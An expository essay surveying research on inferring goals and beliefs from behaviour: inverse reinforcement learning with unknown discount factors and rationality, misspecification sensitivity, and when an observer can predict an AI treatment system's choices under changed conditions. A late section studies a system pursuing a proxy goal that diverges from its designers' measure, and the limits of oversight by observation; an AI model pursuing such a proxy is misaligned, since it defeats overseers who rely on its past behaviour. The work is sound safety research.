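An observer rarely knows someone's discount factor. Doctors may share the goal of getting a patient off a ventilator, for instance, but differ in how much weight they give to the next few hours. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study agents that share a reward function and an environment but have different discount factors, which the observer doesn't know. They assume that the reward depends only on the state.

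In a small test environment with two entropy-regularised agents, every pair of discount factors tested was consistent with the agents' behaviour. Each pair gave a different reward function, unique up to a constant. About 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks, with an error above 0.5 on the paper's measure. An observer who guessed the discount factors wrongly would therefore recover a definite reward function but could not tell from the data that it was wrong.

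With a third agent, only the true combination of the three discount factors was consistent with any reward function. Yao and colleagues found this by trying every combination in steps of 0.01, about a million in all, in each of three test environments. Each extra agent adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong guesses soon lead to contradictions.

That result relies on knowing the policies exactly. Yao and colleagues note that their program only has to match the agents' behaviour to within a margin, which allows more combinations. The result also assumes that the agents are noisy in the way the observer expects. For agents that make no mistakes, they offer a second program, which ranked three agents correctly by patience but didn't recover their exact discount factors.

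## What if the agent's rationality is unknown as well?

Suppose that on every trip, a passenger stops for a coffee while the gate is closing and misses the flight. The passenger may want to catch the flight but keep misjudging the time, or may prefer the coffee. The methods for recovering a reward function assume that the agent turns rewards into actions either perfectly or with a kind of noise the observer knows. An observer who can't assume this has to work out both what the passenger wants and how good the passenger is at getting it.

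Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into two parts. One is the reward function R. The other is what they call the planner, p, which is the rule that turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. (It has nothing to do with the software that searches for plans.) The agent's policy π is what the planner makes of the reward function:

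p(R) = π

To make the observer's task as easy as they can, they assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. The observer can then already predict everything the agent will do, and only has to divide the policy into p and R.

### Why every reward function fits

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives. The passenger's behaviour therefore fits a love of flying, a love of coffee or a wish to walk in circles, as long as each is paired with a suitable planner.

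Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme explanations, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy. The table applies them to the passenger's two choices. The numbers are the rewards for each action.

| Action | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right (what the passenger does) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Turn left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop for coffee (what the passenger does) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
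| Walk on to the gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three passengers with different goals and different ways of choosing actions would all turn right and stop for coffee. The indifferent passenger wants nothing and just follows the observed passenger's policy. The greedy passenger gets a point for doing exactly what the observed passenger does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-greedy passenger loses a point for the same actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

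Sensible explanations have a similar problem, because each has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. If the passenger's behaviour fits someone who wants to catch the flight and is bad at judging time, it also fits someone who wants to miss it but makes every decision as if they had the opposite goal.

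Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help. If the description of each situation includes the hall, a single policy can cover every hall the airport might build, and the planner that ignores its input returns the agent's actual action in all of them. In the earlier example, moving the friend to Gate 1 could show whether a passenger came for the friend or for the flight. But if the passenger follows the friend to Gate 1, an observer who knows nothing about the planner can still believe that the passenger wants the flight but goes to the wrong gate whenever the friend is there.

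### How much a helper could lose

Suppose a robot has to take the passenger to a gate without knowing which one they want. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017: whatever policy the robot follows, under some reward function its regret is at least half the largest possible for any policy and any reward function.

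To see why, let M be the largest possible regret, and R a reward function under which it occurs. M is the gap between the best and worst policies under R. Under −R, those policies swap places, so the robot's regrets under R and −R add up to M, and at least one of them must be M/2 or more. For example, if the right gate is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, M is 2. A robot that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1, whichever gate the passenger wants, and a robot that always picks the same gate may have a regret of 2.

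This is a worst case that matters only to an observer who has no reason to dismiss −R. A referee whose report NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper thought that it added little to the result of Everitt and colleagues, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their discussion of simplicity more.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible explanation

Similar results in other fields, known as no-free-lunch theorems, show that inference is hopeless without assumptions. The usual response is to apply Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. It seems simpler to suppose that a passenger wants to catch the flight and misjudges time than that they want to miss it and do the opposite of what would achieve that.

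Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. Take the shortest program for any explanation (p, R) that fits the policy. Adding an instruction to apply p to R turns it into a program for the policy. A second instruction can wrap that policy in a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero. The result is a program for the indifferent explanation. If the additions take at most c bits,

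K(indifferent) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy explanations. If we take (p, R) to be the simplest explanation, the three degenerate explanations are all within c bits of it. An explanation and its mirror image are also within c bits of each other, because two minus signs are enough to turn one into the other.

So far this is proved, for any programming language in which the additions take at most c bits. But an explanation can be close to the simplest and still be more complex than the sensible one. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the indifferent explanation were 20 bits longer than the sensible one, the observer would start out thinking it about a million times less likely. Occam's razor misleads the observer only if the sensible explanation is clearly more complex than the simplest one. Armstrong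 and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and call their arguments mostly qualitative.

They first point out that a sensible explanation must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need a number for every such case. The degenerate explanations need no such numbers. The greedy passenger, for example, never makes a mistake. They also cite evidence that people disagree about which behaviour is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In a study of choices between gambles, participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands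 of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

The argument from detail is weaker than it looks, because the policy is complex too and already contains what each person would pay for chocolate after seeing each number. If human brains combine something like goals with a flawed planner, the shortest program for the policy might compute it that way. The degenerate explanations would then be the sensible one plus a few extra instructions, and Occam's razor would rule them out. The disagreements between people are better evidence, because two people can know everything about the effect on chocolate prices and still disagree about whether to call it an error. The referee had called the underlying assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing after reading the reply.

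The choice of programming language also matters. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. An explanation's complexity in two languages differs by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that length has no upper limit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and admit that nobody has settled what this means. They argue that c should be small in ordinary languages, where finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop. An observer who chose a language because it led to sensible verdicts about people would be relying on those verdicts rather than on simplicity.

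Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent explanation, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate explanations, but it still allows an observer to describe the passenger as indifferent at the turning and greedy at the café.

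### Does it matter, if the predictions are right?

An obvious objection is that the degenerate explanations are useless. A reward for "doing what the passenger does" doesn't help predict what the passenger will do at a railway station, whereas someone who misjudges time at airports will probably misjudge it there too.

The complaint is fair if the observer has seen only part of the policy, since looking for a simple rule behind the passenger's behaviour may well be the best way to predict the rest. But the observer can still attach any reward function to the predicted policy. A sensible explanation and its mirror image make exactly the same predictions at the station, so accurate prediction can't show which is right.

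Prediction is also not enough for everything an observer may want to do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must then find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is easy only in the sense that computation is unlimited and the data are complete, and Christiano considers it wide open.

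Christiano is interested in machines that make better decisions than people do. A robot with a perfect model of a passenger who stops for coffee and misses a flight could copy that behaviour exactly, but it would miss the flight too. To do better, it needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls the error model, which describes those mistakes, "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't produce an error model by improving its predictions, because even a model that predicts every action perfectly doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

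Christiano thinks that simple error models are good enough in narrow areas such as driving, where people are roughly rational, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that a better science of the mind might show that the question has no definite answer. If the brain is optimising anything, he writes, it is most likely reproductive success, which isn't what someone trying to help the passenger is looking for.

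### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The simplest solution is to assume, as in Dennett's intentional stance, that the agent usually does what is best for it. This assumption rules out the anti-greedy passenger and the one who wants to miss the flight.

The assumption doesn't exclude the other two degenerate explanations. The greedy passenger is perfectly rational, because they do exactly what the reward function rewards. The indifferent passenger can't make a mistake either, because every action gets the same reward. The observer therefore has to restrict the reward functions too, for instance to rewards for reaching certain places.

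Even if the observer allows for mistakes, a repeated error will look like a preference. Suppose the observer assumes that a passenger who prefers the flight stops for coffee by mistake 12 per cent of the time, and that one who prefers coffee stops 88 per cent of the time. After ten missed flights, the evidence favours a preference for coffee by more than 400 million to one. If the passenger prefers the flight but misjudges the time on every trip, watching more trips makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

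### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. An example is "nobody buys a ticket for a flight they want to miss". The observer can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that no description of what is the case can establish what ought to be.

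People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people already share such assumptions. The assumption in the ticket example excludes the mirror image and leaves the explanation that the passenger misjudges time. But if the assumption is false of some passenger, perhaps one who is afraid of flying and bought the ticket to please a relative, nothing in that passenger's behaviour will force the observer to give it up. Shared assumptions are also least reliable where people disagree about what is rational.

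The observer can also do the opposite, assuming the agent's goal and inferring its beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server in a game, who gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. With some further restrictions on what the server might believe, the observer can infer those beliefs from the server's choices. The assumed goal is plausible in sport, where the rules define winning, but it would be wrong for a player who was saving energy for the next match.

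A normative assumption can also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose the airport shows passengers an advertisement and they buy the perfume. They may have wanted it all along, or the advertisement may have led them to act against their own interests. Both explanations fit the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann define a machine as overriding people's reward function if it puts them in situations where their own behaviour serves that reward function badly. Applying this definition requires first deciding what the reward function is.

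### Asking people, or looking inside them

The passenger could tell the observer, "I wish I hadn't stopped." In practice this would settle the matter for most people, but what the passenger says is also part of their policy. A passenger who wants to miss flights and always says the opposite of what they mean would say the same thing. So the observer has to assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. This seems much safer than assuming they never misjudge time, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

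Looking at how the agent reaches its decisions can reveal things that its choices don't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand could beat. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. She calls his bet, which fits both goals.

Now suppose that the observer can read Alice's program, which is one of two that make the same choice here. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, so this Alice wants the money. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half, so this Alice wants to lose.

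However, the observer has to know that a variable called "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. Labels in a program can be wrong, and the internal states of brains and neural networks have no labels. Evidence from inside the agent therefore narrows down the explanations only if the observer also assumes something about what the agent's parts mean. Observing Alice when she knows Bob's hand would also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that drawing conclusions from this already assumes a great deal about how people pursue their goals.

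### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

No model of human rationality will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with two planners. The agent's real planner g turns the true reward function R* into a policy, and the observer, who believes that the planner is f, looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy:

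f(R′) = g(R*)

The observer's model is robust to the error if every such R′ is close enough to R*.

Some errors about the agent's rationality are harmless. Suppose the agent chooses better actions more often, and a parameter β sets how strongly the actions' values influence its choices. If the observer assumes a β of 10 when the true value is 3, the inferred rewards will be 0.3 times the true ones, which rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer using this model can still infer which policies are optimal if the agent plans in some other way, as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The passenger who misses every flight by mistake doesn't meet this condition. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour isn't robust to any error about how the agent chooses.

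Errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that these can lead to a reward function with different optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even a small error may not give a similar result, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if the orders are exactly opposite. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to lie within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one. This holds for every planner whose behaviour is unchanged by potential shaping, including all the standard ones, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens.

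The corridor with squares A, B and C shows how this can happen. The agent still gets 1 for entering C and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes that it behaves optimally with a discount factor of 0.91. A reward function with a potential of 50 at B then fits the agent's behaviour:

| Move | Inferred reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | 45.5 |
| B to C | −49 |
| B to A | −50 |
| A into the wall | 0 |

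With a discount factor of 0.91, entering C from B gives −49 and pacing between B and A forever gives −50, so entering C is best. With the true factor of 0.9, pacing gives about −47.6, so a robot that used the inferred rewards with the correct discount factor would never enter C.

The same applies to errors about what actions do. The observer believes that a step on the wet floor at B succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the observer infers a reward of 100 for entering C and −396 for slipping, the step has an expected reward of 0.8, the same as under the original rewards. But if the step really succeeds 79 per cent of the time, its expected reward under the inferred rewards is about −4.2.

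These examples need large rewards that nearly cancel out. In the corridor, an error of 0.01 causes trouble only if the potential at B exceeds about 21, and an error of 0.001 would do so only above 211. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so some reward function always fits the behaviour and gives bad results. An observer who prefers small rewards might never choose such a function.

Skalse and Abate also prove that for any planner that responds smoothly to changes in the rewards, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to inferring the opposite reward function. For example, one passenger chooses Gate 2 on 50.1 per cent of trips because they slightly prefer it, and another chooses it on 49.9 per cent because they slightly prefer Gate 1. Their policies are almost the same, but their reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1, because the distance measure ignores the strength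 of a preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

They also suggest restricting the reward functions that the observer considers. If the observer knows that only one move in the corridor carries a reward, assuming the wrong discount factor does no harm, because the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But the true reward function must also satisfy the restriction, and it doesn't if the agent values more than one move.

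## How far does past behaviour fix what an agent will do in new conditions?

An observer trying to infer an agent's reward function usually has to know what the agent's actions do, and assumes that the agent knows this too. Bellot and colleagues instead consider an observer who knows what the agent is trying to achieve, but not what it believes about how the world works. They ask how much this observer can learn from the agent's past behaviour about what it will do when conditions change.

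For example, the observer at the airport knows that both passengers want to reach Gate 2, but doesn't know where each believes the side door leads.

Bellot and colleagues' main example is an AI system that chooses treatments for patients. The observer sees each patient's blood pressure, the treatment the system chooses and how well the patient does, measured by a number from 0 to 1 called the utility. The system always chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility according to its world model.

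The system is also grounded, meaning that its beliefs about what each treatment does are correct for the patients it has been treating. Bellot and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a system that learned by trial and error in the same hospital. They also assume that the system has tried every treatment in every situation at least occasionally, and that the observer has seen enough cases to know all the probabilities exactly.

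As long as nothing changes, this observer can predict the system's preferred treatment from the patients' results alone, because the preferred treatment is the one that works best. Prediction becomes difficult when the hospital wants to use the system on patients who differ from those it has treated.

### Causes and interventions

Bellot and colleagues describe both the world and the agent's beliefs about it with structural causal models. Such a model lists the variables in a situation and gives a rule for calculating each one from other variables and from hidden factors that vary at random. No variable may influence itself, even indirectly.

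In the medical example, a hidden factor such as the patient's fitness affects both blood pressure and the disease. The result depends on this factor, the blood pressure and the treatment.

An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, a second drug might hold every patient's blood pressure at the same level. The hidden factor then no longer affects blood pressure, but it still affects the disease.

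Giving a patient a particular blood pressure is different from observing patients who already have it. Those patients may be unusually fit, and the treatment may work on them for that reason. Giving an unfit patient the same blood pressure might not make the treatment work.

Bellot and colleagues assume only that an AI system behaves as if it used a structural causal model, not that it contains one. They support this assumption with a theorem by Halpern and Piermont (2024), which shows that such a model can represent any agent whose preferences between interventions satisfy certain rules of rationality.

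### Two world models that fit the same patients

Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, two treatments (A and B), and two blood pressure levels (0 and 1). The observer can't see a patient's type. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1.

The table shows two world models that the system might have, each named after the treatment it favours for the new patients. Each cell gives the result of treatment A, then treatment B.

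| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Results at usual blood pressure | Model A: results at level 1 | Model B: results at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| 2 | 0 | bad, good | good, bad | bad, bad |
| 3 | 0 | good, bad | good, bad | bad, good |
| 4 | 1 | good, good | good, good | good, good |
| 5 | 0 | bad, bad | good, bad | bad, good |
| Share of good results | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |

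Both models fit everything that happened before the second drug arrived. They differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure had never been at level 1. Under Model A, treatment A will now work for 80 per cent of patients and treatment B for 40 per cent. Under Model B, the figures are 20 and 80 per cent.

A system with Model A would choose A, and an observer could not have learned this by watching it in the old conditions, however long they watched. The observer might expect it to choose B, because B worked for every patient whose blood pressure was already at level 1, while A worked for only half of them. But those patients were all of types 1 and 4, and patients of other types may respond differently.

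### When the observer can rule out a choice

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action in the new conditions, whichever possible world model the agent has. They call it strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous action.

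To rule out a treatment d\*, the observer has to show that some other treatment d has a higher expected utility in every world model that fits the observations. Suppose for now that results are either good or bad, and that the system has no other information about a patient. Let z be the blood pressure that the second drug produces.

The drug changes nothing for patients whose blood pressure would have been z anyway, so their results stay the same. The observer has no data on how anyone else does at z. At worst, all these other patients do badly on d, so its success rate is at least

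P_d(z, good)

This is the probability that a patient who gets treatment d has blood pressure z and does well. At best, all the other patients do well on d\*, so its success rate is at most

1 − P_d\*(z, bad)

The observer can rule out d\* exactly when the lowest possible success rate of some d is higher than the highest possible success rate of d\*. This means that

P_d(z, good) + P_d\*(z, bad) > 1

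If no treatment d meets this condition, at least one world model fits all the observations and makes d\* as good as any other choice. Model A is an example, because in it every patient whose blood pressure the drug changes does well on A and badly on B.

In the medical example, 40 per cent of patients given B had blood pressure at level 1 and did well, and 20 per cent of patients given A had it at level 1 and did badly. B's success rate minus A's is therefore at least 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. With the treatments swapped, the same calculation shows that A's success rate minus B's is at least 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. B's success rate could be anywhere from 0.4 lower than A's to 0.8 higher, so the observer can't rule out either treatment as the better one.

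Suppose that 90 per cent of patients already have blood pressure z, and that among them treatment d works for 90 per cent and d\* for 50 per cent. In the new conditions, the success rate of d is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and that of d\* is at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. The system must believe that d is better by at least 0.26, so the observer can rule out d\*.

If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the condition is simpler. Let p be the share of patients who already have blood pressure z. Among those patients, the success rate of d must exceed that of d\* by more than (1 − p)/p, which is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 0.67 when p is 0.6. When p is 0.5 or less, the condition can't be met, because (1 − p)/p is at least 1 and two success rates can't differ by more than 1. In the medical example p was 0.4, so no results could have made the system predictable.

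Past behaviour is therefore a good guide only if the new conditions were common while the observer was watching. If they almost never occurred, as with a system that has only acted in tests, the difference between two actions can lie almost anywhere from −1 to 1.

### What the agent sees before it decides

A doctor would usually know more about a patient than their blood pressure, and the full version of the theorem allows for this. Let c be what the system sees before it decides, such as that the patient has a headache. For each treatment d, let p_d be the probability of blood pressure z, q_d the probability of z together with c, and s_d the average utility among patients with both. The observer can rule out d\* if and only if, for some other treatment d,

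s_d q_d / (q_d + 1 − p_d) > (s_d\* q_d\* + 1 − p_d\*) / (q_d\* + 1 − p_d\*)

The sum below each line is the largest share of patients who could have headaches once everyone's blood pressure is z. It includes the patients who already have headaches and blood pressure z, plus everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes, since the drug might give all of them headaches.

Suppose 90 per cent of patients already have blood pressure z, and the two treatments work for 90 and 50 per cent of them. If half of these patients have headaches, and the treatments work equally well whether or not a patient has a headache, the advantage of d for a patient with a headache is at least 0.15. If only a tenth have headaches, the lower limit falls to −0.34 and the observer can no longer rule out d\*, because most of the patients with headaches in the new conditions could be people whose blood pressure the drug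 had changed.

### More environments and vaguer changes

Watching the agent in several environments can help, as long as the agent is grounded in all of them. Suppose the hospital plans to give everyone the second drug and also put them on a diet. Only half of its present patients have the relevant blood pressure and follow the diet. If d works for 90 per cent of that half and the other treatment works for 50 per cent, the lower limit on the advantage of d is −0.3. But suppose the system has also been used in a trial where everyone took the drug and 90 per cent happened to follow the diet. If the success rates among those 90 per cent are the same, this trial alone raises the limit to 0.26.

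Bellot and colleagues prove that extra environments of this kind never widen the limits. The observer can also take the lowest success rate of d from one environment and the highest success rate of d\* from another.

They present their formula for several environments as exact, but they prove this only for two, and with three it can miss a prediction. Suppose only 1 per cent of patients in the ordinary hospital have both the blood pressure and the diet. In a trial of the drug alone, 40 per cent follow the diet, and in a trial of the diet alone, 40 per cent have the blood pressure. In each trial, these 40 per cent all do well on d and badly on d\*. The formula gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so it doesn't rule out d\*. But the two groups can overlap only in the 1 per cent who have both in the ordinary hospital, so at least 79 per cent of patients would do well on d and badly on d\*. The observer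 can therefore rule out d\*.

Sometimes the agent knows that something will change but not how. For example, the hospital might tell the system only that blood pressure will work differently in its new patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any difference between the treatments from −1 to 1, whatever happened before. The system might believe that every patient's blood pressure will switch to the other level, and the observer has never seen how any given patient does at their other level.

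A little information about the change narrows this range. Suppose the system moves to a hospital with older patients, and both it and the observer know that 90 per cent of them have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40 per cent before. For patients at level 1, the lower limit is about −0.56 for B's advantage over A, and −1 for A's advantage over B. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that these limits aren't always the best possible. The formula for the −1 limit allows success rates above 100 per cent for B. Capping this rate at 100 per cent raises the limit to about −0.89, which is still far too low to rule out B.

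### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether a system believes its decisions are fair. Kusner and colleagues (2017) define a decision as fair to a person if they would have fared equally well had they belonged to a different group, for instance the other sex. The fairness gap is how much better or worse members of one group would have done had they belonged to the other.

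No one can observe the same person as both a woman and a man. If a decision works for 70 per cent of women with a certain medical history, the system may believe that it would have worked for all of them had they been men, or for none. The gap between that imagined success rate and the actual one can therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so behaviour in this setting can't show whether the system considers its decisions unfair or roughly fair.

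They also consider direct discrimination, which they measure by changing a person's group while holding everything else about them fixed. They point out that behaviour limits what the system can believe about this. But by their formula, the range of possible values is still at least 1 wide and includes zero, because the two groups' shares of the patients can't add up to more than 1.

The observer can learn more about harm. On the definition Bellot and colleagues use, a treatment harms a patient who does badly on it but would have done well on some baseline treatment. Let s be the success rate of the chosen treatment and b that of the baseline. The probability of harm must then lie between

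max(0, b − s) and min(b, 1 − s)

For treatment B with A as the baseline, s is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so the system may believe that B harms between 0 and 40 per cent of patients. If A is the chosen treatment and B the baseline, the range is 20 to 60 per cent, so the system must believe that choosing A harms at least 20 per cent of patients.

The paper prints a different formula, which doesn't follow from this definition. If the baseline always works and the chosen treatment never does, every patient suffers harm, but the printed formula gives a probability of zero. The two formulas happen to agree for treatment B with A as the baseline.

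### Agents with slightly wrong beliefs

A real system's beliefs won't be perfectly correct even in familiar conditions. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by letting the probabilities in the agent's world model differ from the true ones by up to a fixed amount, which is 0.1 for any event in the medical example. They sampled sets of probabilities at random within this margin and found lower limits of about −0.55 for B's advantage and −0.88 for A's, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 for a system with correct beliefs.

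Random sampling is unlikely to find the most extreme case. The exact limits follow from the condition for ruling out a treatment, since each of its two probabilities can be at most 0.1 too high. The limit is −0.6 for B. It is −0.9 for A because one of the two probabilities is already zero and can't fall.

The successful prediction still holds with an error of this size. In that case, d was better than d\* by at least 0.26, and errors of 0.1 in both probabilities reduce that minimum to 0.06. If the errors could reach 0.13, the observer could no longer rule out d\*.

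An agent may also fail to choose the best option when the difference is small. If it notices only differences larger than some amount λ, the lower limit must exceed λ, not just zero, for the observer to rule out an option. With a limit of 0.26, the observer can still rule out d\* for an agent that overlooks differences of up to 0.2, but not for one that overlooks differences of up to 0.3.

An observer who knows something about the causes can narrow the limits instead. Suppose the observer and the system know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the disease. The patients who were already at level 1 then show how everyone would do at level 1. Treatment B worked for all of them and A for half, so the system will choose B. This assumption rules out both models in the table, because in each the patient's type affects both blood pressure and the disease. Bellot and colleagues prove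 that the limits also narrow when the assumption holds only among patients who are alike in some other respect that the observer can see.

### Agents that pursue a proxy goal

So far the observer has known the system's goal. But a system may have learned to pursue a proxy, the term AI safety researchers use for something that usually goes along with the intended goal. For example, the hospital measures the patient's recovery by a marker in the blood, while the system pursues a different measure of recovery that usually agrees with the marker.

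Bellot and colleagues assume that when the marker shows a good result, the system also counts the result as good at least 90 per cent of the time. The lower limits then fall to −0.64 for B's advantage over A (0.9 × 0.4 − 1) and −0.82 for A's advantage over B (0.9 × 0.2 − 1). They don't need to assume anything about how well the proxy matches the marker in the new conditions, because the calculation allows for any result among the patients whose blood pressure changes.

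If the observer assumes no link between the proxy and the marker, both limits fall to −1 and the observer can conclude nothing about what the system will do.

Even the 90 per cent assumption is too weak for any prediction, because it covers only good results. The system might count every bad result of the other treatment as good, so the lower limit is 0.9 times a probability, minus 1, which is always below zero. Where d was better than d\* by at least 0.26, the limit would fall to 0.9 × 0.81 − 1, or about −0.27.

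The observer can rule out d\* again by assuming that the system also counts at least 90 per cent of bad results as bad. The limit then becomes 0.9 × (0.81 + 0.45) − 1, or about 0.13. So the observer has to know both that the system values the successes its designers had in mind and that it doesn't value what they would call failures.

Bellot and colleagues leave the system's own choices out of this calculation, although those choices give some information about the proxy. If the system prefers B for patients at level 1, it must expect B to serve the proxy at least as well as A for those patients, who are 40 per cent of the total. Even with no assumed link to the marker, B's advantage in the new conditions is then at least −0.6. But the choices show only which treatment the system prefers, not how strongly, so on their own they can't raise this lower limit above zero.

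### Reading a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, although Bellot and his two co-authors also worked on it. The paper proves that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of the world to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues instead infer the model of the world from the agent's policy and goals. To do this, an observer needs to see the agent pursue several goals, much as recovering a reward function can require seeing it act in several environments.

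The agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain place and then performing a certain action there, and can include alternatives. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see all of them and get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions never change.

Suppose a robot's attempts to step off a wet square each succeed 80 per cent of the time. The observer doesn't know this figure and never sees the robot try. The observer gives the robot a goal that requires it to turn left or right, then make ten attempts, returning to the square each time. If the robot turns left first, it achieves the goal if at most r attempts succeed. If it turns right first, more than r must succeed.

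When r is 7, the robot has a 68 per cent chance of achieving the goal if it turns right, so a competent robot turns right. When r is 8, it turns left, which gives it a 62 per cent chance. The observer tries every value of r and finds that the robot switches to turning left when r reaches 8, so the chance that an attempt succeeds must be between about 74 and 84 per cent. More attempts would give a more precise answer.

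Real agents don't always make the best choice, so Richens and colleagues allow for a failure rate δ. The agent must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, P is the true probability that an action has a certain effect, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

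For the wet square with n = 101, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the truth when δ = 0.1 and within about 0.18 when δ = 0.9. Even an agent that fails often must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even an optimal one, puts no limits on the probabilities. The agent may know which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work.

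The experiments tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. For the latter, the result requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise a robot could toss a coin to decide whether to turn left or right and achieve the goal half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible robot, without knowing anything about the floor.

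### Why the two results are compatible

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term for the probabilities that the agent's own actions will lead from one state to another. Bellot and colleagues' models also cover what would happen if something other than the agent changed a variable.

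In the medical example, Richens and colleagues' method would at best recover how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and result. Bellot and colleagues already assume that the system has these frequencies right and that the observer knows them. Models A and B agree on all of these frequencies, so recovering them couldn't show which model the system has.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose two variables in an environment always change at the same time. An agent can pursue any goal there without knowing which causes the other, but it would need to know this if someone changed one of them from outside.

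The gap would close if the system could give the second drug itself. To use the drug competently in pursuit of many different goals, the system would have to know what the drug does, and the observer could learn this from its choices. What the observer can learn therefore depends on whether the agent can bring about the change itself.

The two observers also differ in what they can do. Richens and colleagues' observer can give the agent new goals and see what it would do. Bellot and colleagues' observer watches an agent with a single goal, and has to assume that the agent's beliefs about familiar conditions are correct. An observer who can set goals doesn't need that assumption. If the agent pursues each goal nearly as well as its own beliefs allow, the observer can use the same method to recover those beliefs, even if they are wrong.

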